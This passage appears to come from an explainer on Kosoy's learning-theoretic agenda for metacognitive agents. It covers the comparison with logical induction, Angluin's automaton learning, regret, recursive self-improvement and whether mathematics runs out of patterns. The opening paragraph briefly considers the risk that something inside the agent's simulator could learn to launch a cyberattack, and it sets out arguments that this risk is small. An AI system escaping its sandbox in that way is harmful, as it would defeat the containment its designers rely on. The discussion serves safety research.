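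Kosoy's later, more detailed definition deliberately ignores these side effects, including any harm to minds inside the simulations, because counting them would usually rule out the free experimentation that learning requires. It divides the agent into a simulator that runs programs, a learner that chooses them, and a controller that acts in the world. The learner receives no outside observations during training, which Kosoy argues makes it unlikely that anything inside the simulator could learn to launch a cyberattack. Kosoy also suggests giving the agent a way to modify itself to become safer, though this would probably require a carefully designed prior. These are arguments that the risk may be small, but the learning guarantee doesn't cover it.

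### Four differences from logical induction

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares metacognitive agents with logical induction on four points. The right-hand column lists what Kosoy wants from a metacognitive agent, not what any existing algorithm achieves.

| | Logical induction | Metacognitive agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee is about | The quality of beliefs | Success at goals in the outside world |
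| Source of data | A fixed sequence of theorems, with no useful rate of convergence | Programs that the agent chooses so as to learn from few runs |
| Computation | Not a concern in its present form | Eventually feasible |
| Use of what it learns | Doesn't improve its own learning process | Improves its own learning process |

The second difference matters a lot in practice. A learner that receives theorems in a fixed order may have to go through an enormous number of irrelevant ones before it reaches any that bear on its decision, while the agent at the door would just run p.

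Demski and Kosoy argued about the first difference in a later discussion. Kosoy asked why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent's beliefs if nobody in the agent's environment can make the trades. Demski accepted this as a weakness of logical induction, but replied that betting arguments had led to many properties that seem desirable for other reasons. Demski also hoped for a broader theory that would include both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy would want such a theory to keep all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism, and didn't think logical induction did.

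### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A metacognitive agent needs a class of hypotheses about programs that it can learn efficiently. Kosoy suggests starting with automata because Dana Angluin's algorithm learns them efficiently using two kinds of query. The algorithm can run the unknown automaton on a chosen input, or propose a complete automaton and get a counterexample if the proposal is wrong.

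Suppose a slow program reads a string of bits and outputs 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton with two states can do the same, but the learner doesn't know this. Angluin's algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Run the program on the empty string. The output is 0, which gives the learner its first state.
2. Run it on the strings 0 and 1. The string 0 gives output 0, so it seems to lead back to the first state. The string 1 gives output 1, so it must lead to a second state.
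3. Extend the string that led to the new state. The string 10 gives 1 and the string 11 gives 0, so a 0 seems to leave the second state unchanged and a 1 seems to lead back to the first.
4. Propose the automaton in which each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it alone. No counterexample exists, so the learner is finished.

After five runs, the agent can predict the slow program's output on a string of a million bits.

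The learner needs counterexamples when different states look alike at first. If the program instead outputs 1 only when the number of 1s leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, the first three runs all give 0. The learner then proposes an automaton that always outputs 0. The counterexample 11 shows that the empty string and the string 1 lead to different states, because appending a 1 to each gives different outputs. The learner then tests every recorded string with a 1 appended, and finds all three states.

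For an automaton with n states, the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. With ten states, a two-symbol alphabet and counterexamples of up to 20 symbols, it needs at most 5,700 runs, while there are over a million 20-bit strings. Without counterexamples, it might have to try nearly all the strings, as in the password game.

A real agent has no one to supply counterexamples, so it needs another way to get them. Kosoy describes two that already work. One is to test the proposal on random samples, which is enough if the agent only has to be right about programs from a known distribution. A proposal that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 tests. The agent should choose the tests at random, because a worst-case adversary who knew which inputs would be tested could make the proposal fail only on the others.

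The second method applies when the agent must answer a series of questions about what programs will output. It answers according to its current proposal, and any wrong answer becomes a counterexample. For an automaton with 1,000 states, the agent makes at most 999 mistakes.

Kosoy hopes to extend this to planning, using failed plans to find counterexamples. The agent would use its current hypothesis about computations to simplify the quoted prior until it could find an optimal plan. The hypothesis might predict that this plan will earn 10 on average. The agent would then simulate the plan on worlds sampled from the prior. If the average were only 6, the hypothesis would have to be wrong somewhere, and the agent would look for a program whose output it had predicted incorrectly. Kosoy assumes that the agent can sample from the prior efficiently and that it has some way to turn a plan's shortfall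 into a specific counterexample, but neither assumption holds in general.

The agent can also miss an error when its plan succeeds. If its hypothesis correctly predicts that plan A will earn 10 but wrongly predicts that plan B will earn 3 instead of 20, the agent will choose A, get what it expected, and have no failure to learn from. The usual remedy is optimism, as in Kosoy's bandit algorithm, but here that would require an efficient way to find the most favourable hypothesis that the agent hasn't ruled out.

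Kosoy speculates that when sampling from the prior takes too much computation, the agent could treat its growing supply of computing power as a kind of time. Its estimates with more and more computation would form a sequence, and the agent would try to predict the next terms. This is easy if a deterministic automaton generates the sequence, because the sequence must eventually repeat, as the last digits of the powers of 3 do.

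### Regret and self-improvement

Metacognitive regret compares the agent with policies that can also run programs but don't know the outputs in advance. At the door, the agent incurs regret if it doesn't run p when p is fast, but not if it leaves the door closed when p is hopelessly slow. A definition that ignored the computer would require only the reward that the agent can guarantee without knowing any program's output. At the door, that reward is 0, which is too low a standard because the agent could have run p. Comparing the agent with someone who knows every program's output would set a standard that is impossible to meet if p takes 2^100 steps, and Kosoy notes that this standard leads back to AIXI.

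Kosoy's funding appeal for CORAL lists recursive self-improvement among the things a theory of metacognitive agents should formalize, and Kosoy has also proposed a definition of it. In this definition, each hypothesis about computations comes with a recommended prior for learning further details. For example, the hypothesis that a family of programs has periodic outputs might recommend a prior over the lengths of the periods. The agent's hypothesis class must also contain the claim that this recommended prior is correct, and the claim must not be much more complex than the original hypothesis. An agent with a good regret bound for such a class can learn a fact and then use it to learn other things faster.

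The recommended prior is the output of a program, so a belief that it is correct is partly a belief about itself. Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist in games, to show that such a belief always has a consistent interpretation. This proves that the definition makes sense, but it doesn't provide an agent that satisfies the definition, let alone an efficient one.

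Kosoy presented this definition in 2023, and the reading list includes a recorded talk called "Towards a Theory of Metacognitive Agents". Kosoy's *video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda*, recorded for students in early 2024, don't cover metacognitive agents but refer viewers to an older talk on them.

### Whether mathematics runs out of patterns

An agent that learns about computations might eventually find every useful pattern, after which each new output would be either predictable or random. Kosoy has asked whether mathematics has finite information content in this sense. Because the halting problem is undecidable, there will always be more facts to learn, but most of them could be random.

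One precise version of the question is whether a fixed algorithm, given a suitable infinite string of random bits, can work out the output of any program. The algorithm would contain all the patterns, and the random string would contain the noise. Kosoy's first answer was yes, because of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Its binary digits are random in a strict formal sense, but they also reveal which programs halt.

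Suppose the constant begins 0.101 in binary, so it lies between 0.625 and 0.75. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−L) to a total whenever a program of L bits halts. Once the total reaches 0.625, the remaining programs can add less than 0.125 between them. A program of three bits or fewer would add at least 0.125 by itself, so any program that short that is still running will never halt.

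Kosoy later pointed out that this procedure is guaranteed to finish only if the digits are correct. If someone supplied 0.110 instead, the total would never reach 0.75 and the algorithm would run forever. The method is also far too slow to be useful to a real agent. Kosoy therefore asked whether an efficient algorithm could do the same with a string that efficient tests cannot distinguish from a random one. She eventually concluded that this was probably the wrong question and that infradistributions might give a better one.

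In a later formulation, the question is instead whether mathematics is infinitely rich. This requires more than every true hypothesis leaving out some fact, because an agent could memorize the missing fact. Even leaving out infinitely many facts isn't enough, because they might all follow from one fact that the agent could memorize. For example, an agent that has memorized that 2 + 2 = 4 can predict the output of all the infinitely many programs that begin "if 2 + 2 = 4, print 0 and stop".

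Kosoy's third attempt defines mathematics as rich if every true hypothesis has a more detailed true version that the agent could never reach by adding a finite number of observations to the original. Each refinement would then require a new pattern, not just more memorized facts. Kosoy thinks mathematics very probably meets this condition, at least when the hypotheses are something like automata, but hasn't proved it.
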